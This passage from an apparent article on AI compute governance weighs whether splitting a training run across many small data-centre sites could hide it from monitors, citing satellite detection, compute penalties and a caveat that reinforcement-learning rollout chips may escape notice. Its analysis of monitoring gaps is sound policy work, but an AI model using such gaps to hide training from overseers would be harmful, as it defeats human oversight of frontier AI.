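The sites would still be visible, though. Epoch AI followed the construction of Horinger in satellite images and identified a single operating 42-megawatt building by its cooling equipment. To hide, a developer would have to use much smaller sites, which would reduce the run's effective compute. Fifty 10-megawatt sites could hold the same 350,000 H100-equivalents as five 100-megawatt sites, but by Epoch AI's rule they would achieve 4.9 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10²⁶. The penalties that Horoi and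 colleagues measured with 64 replicas of a small model would reduce the fifty-site figure to between 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 3.9 × 10²⁶.

A few large linked sites are therefore about as easy to observe as one giant campus, as long as monitors count an owner's sites together. Small clusters are harder to observe but can only train models well below the frontier. Transformer points out that Heim and Pilz's argument may hold less well for reinforcement learning, because monitors could find the central trainer and still miss most of the chips that generate the attempts it trains on.
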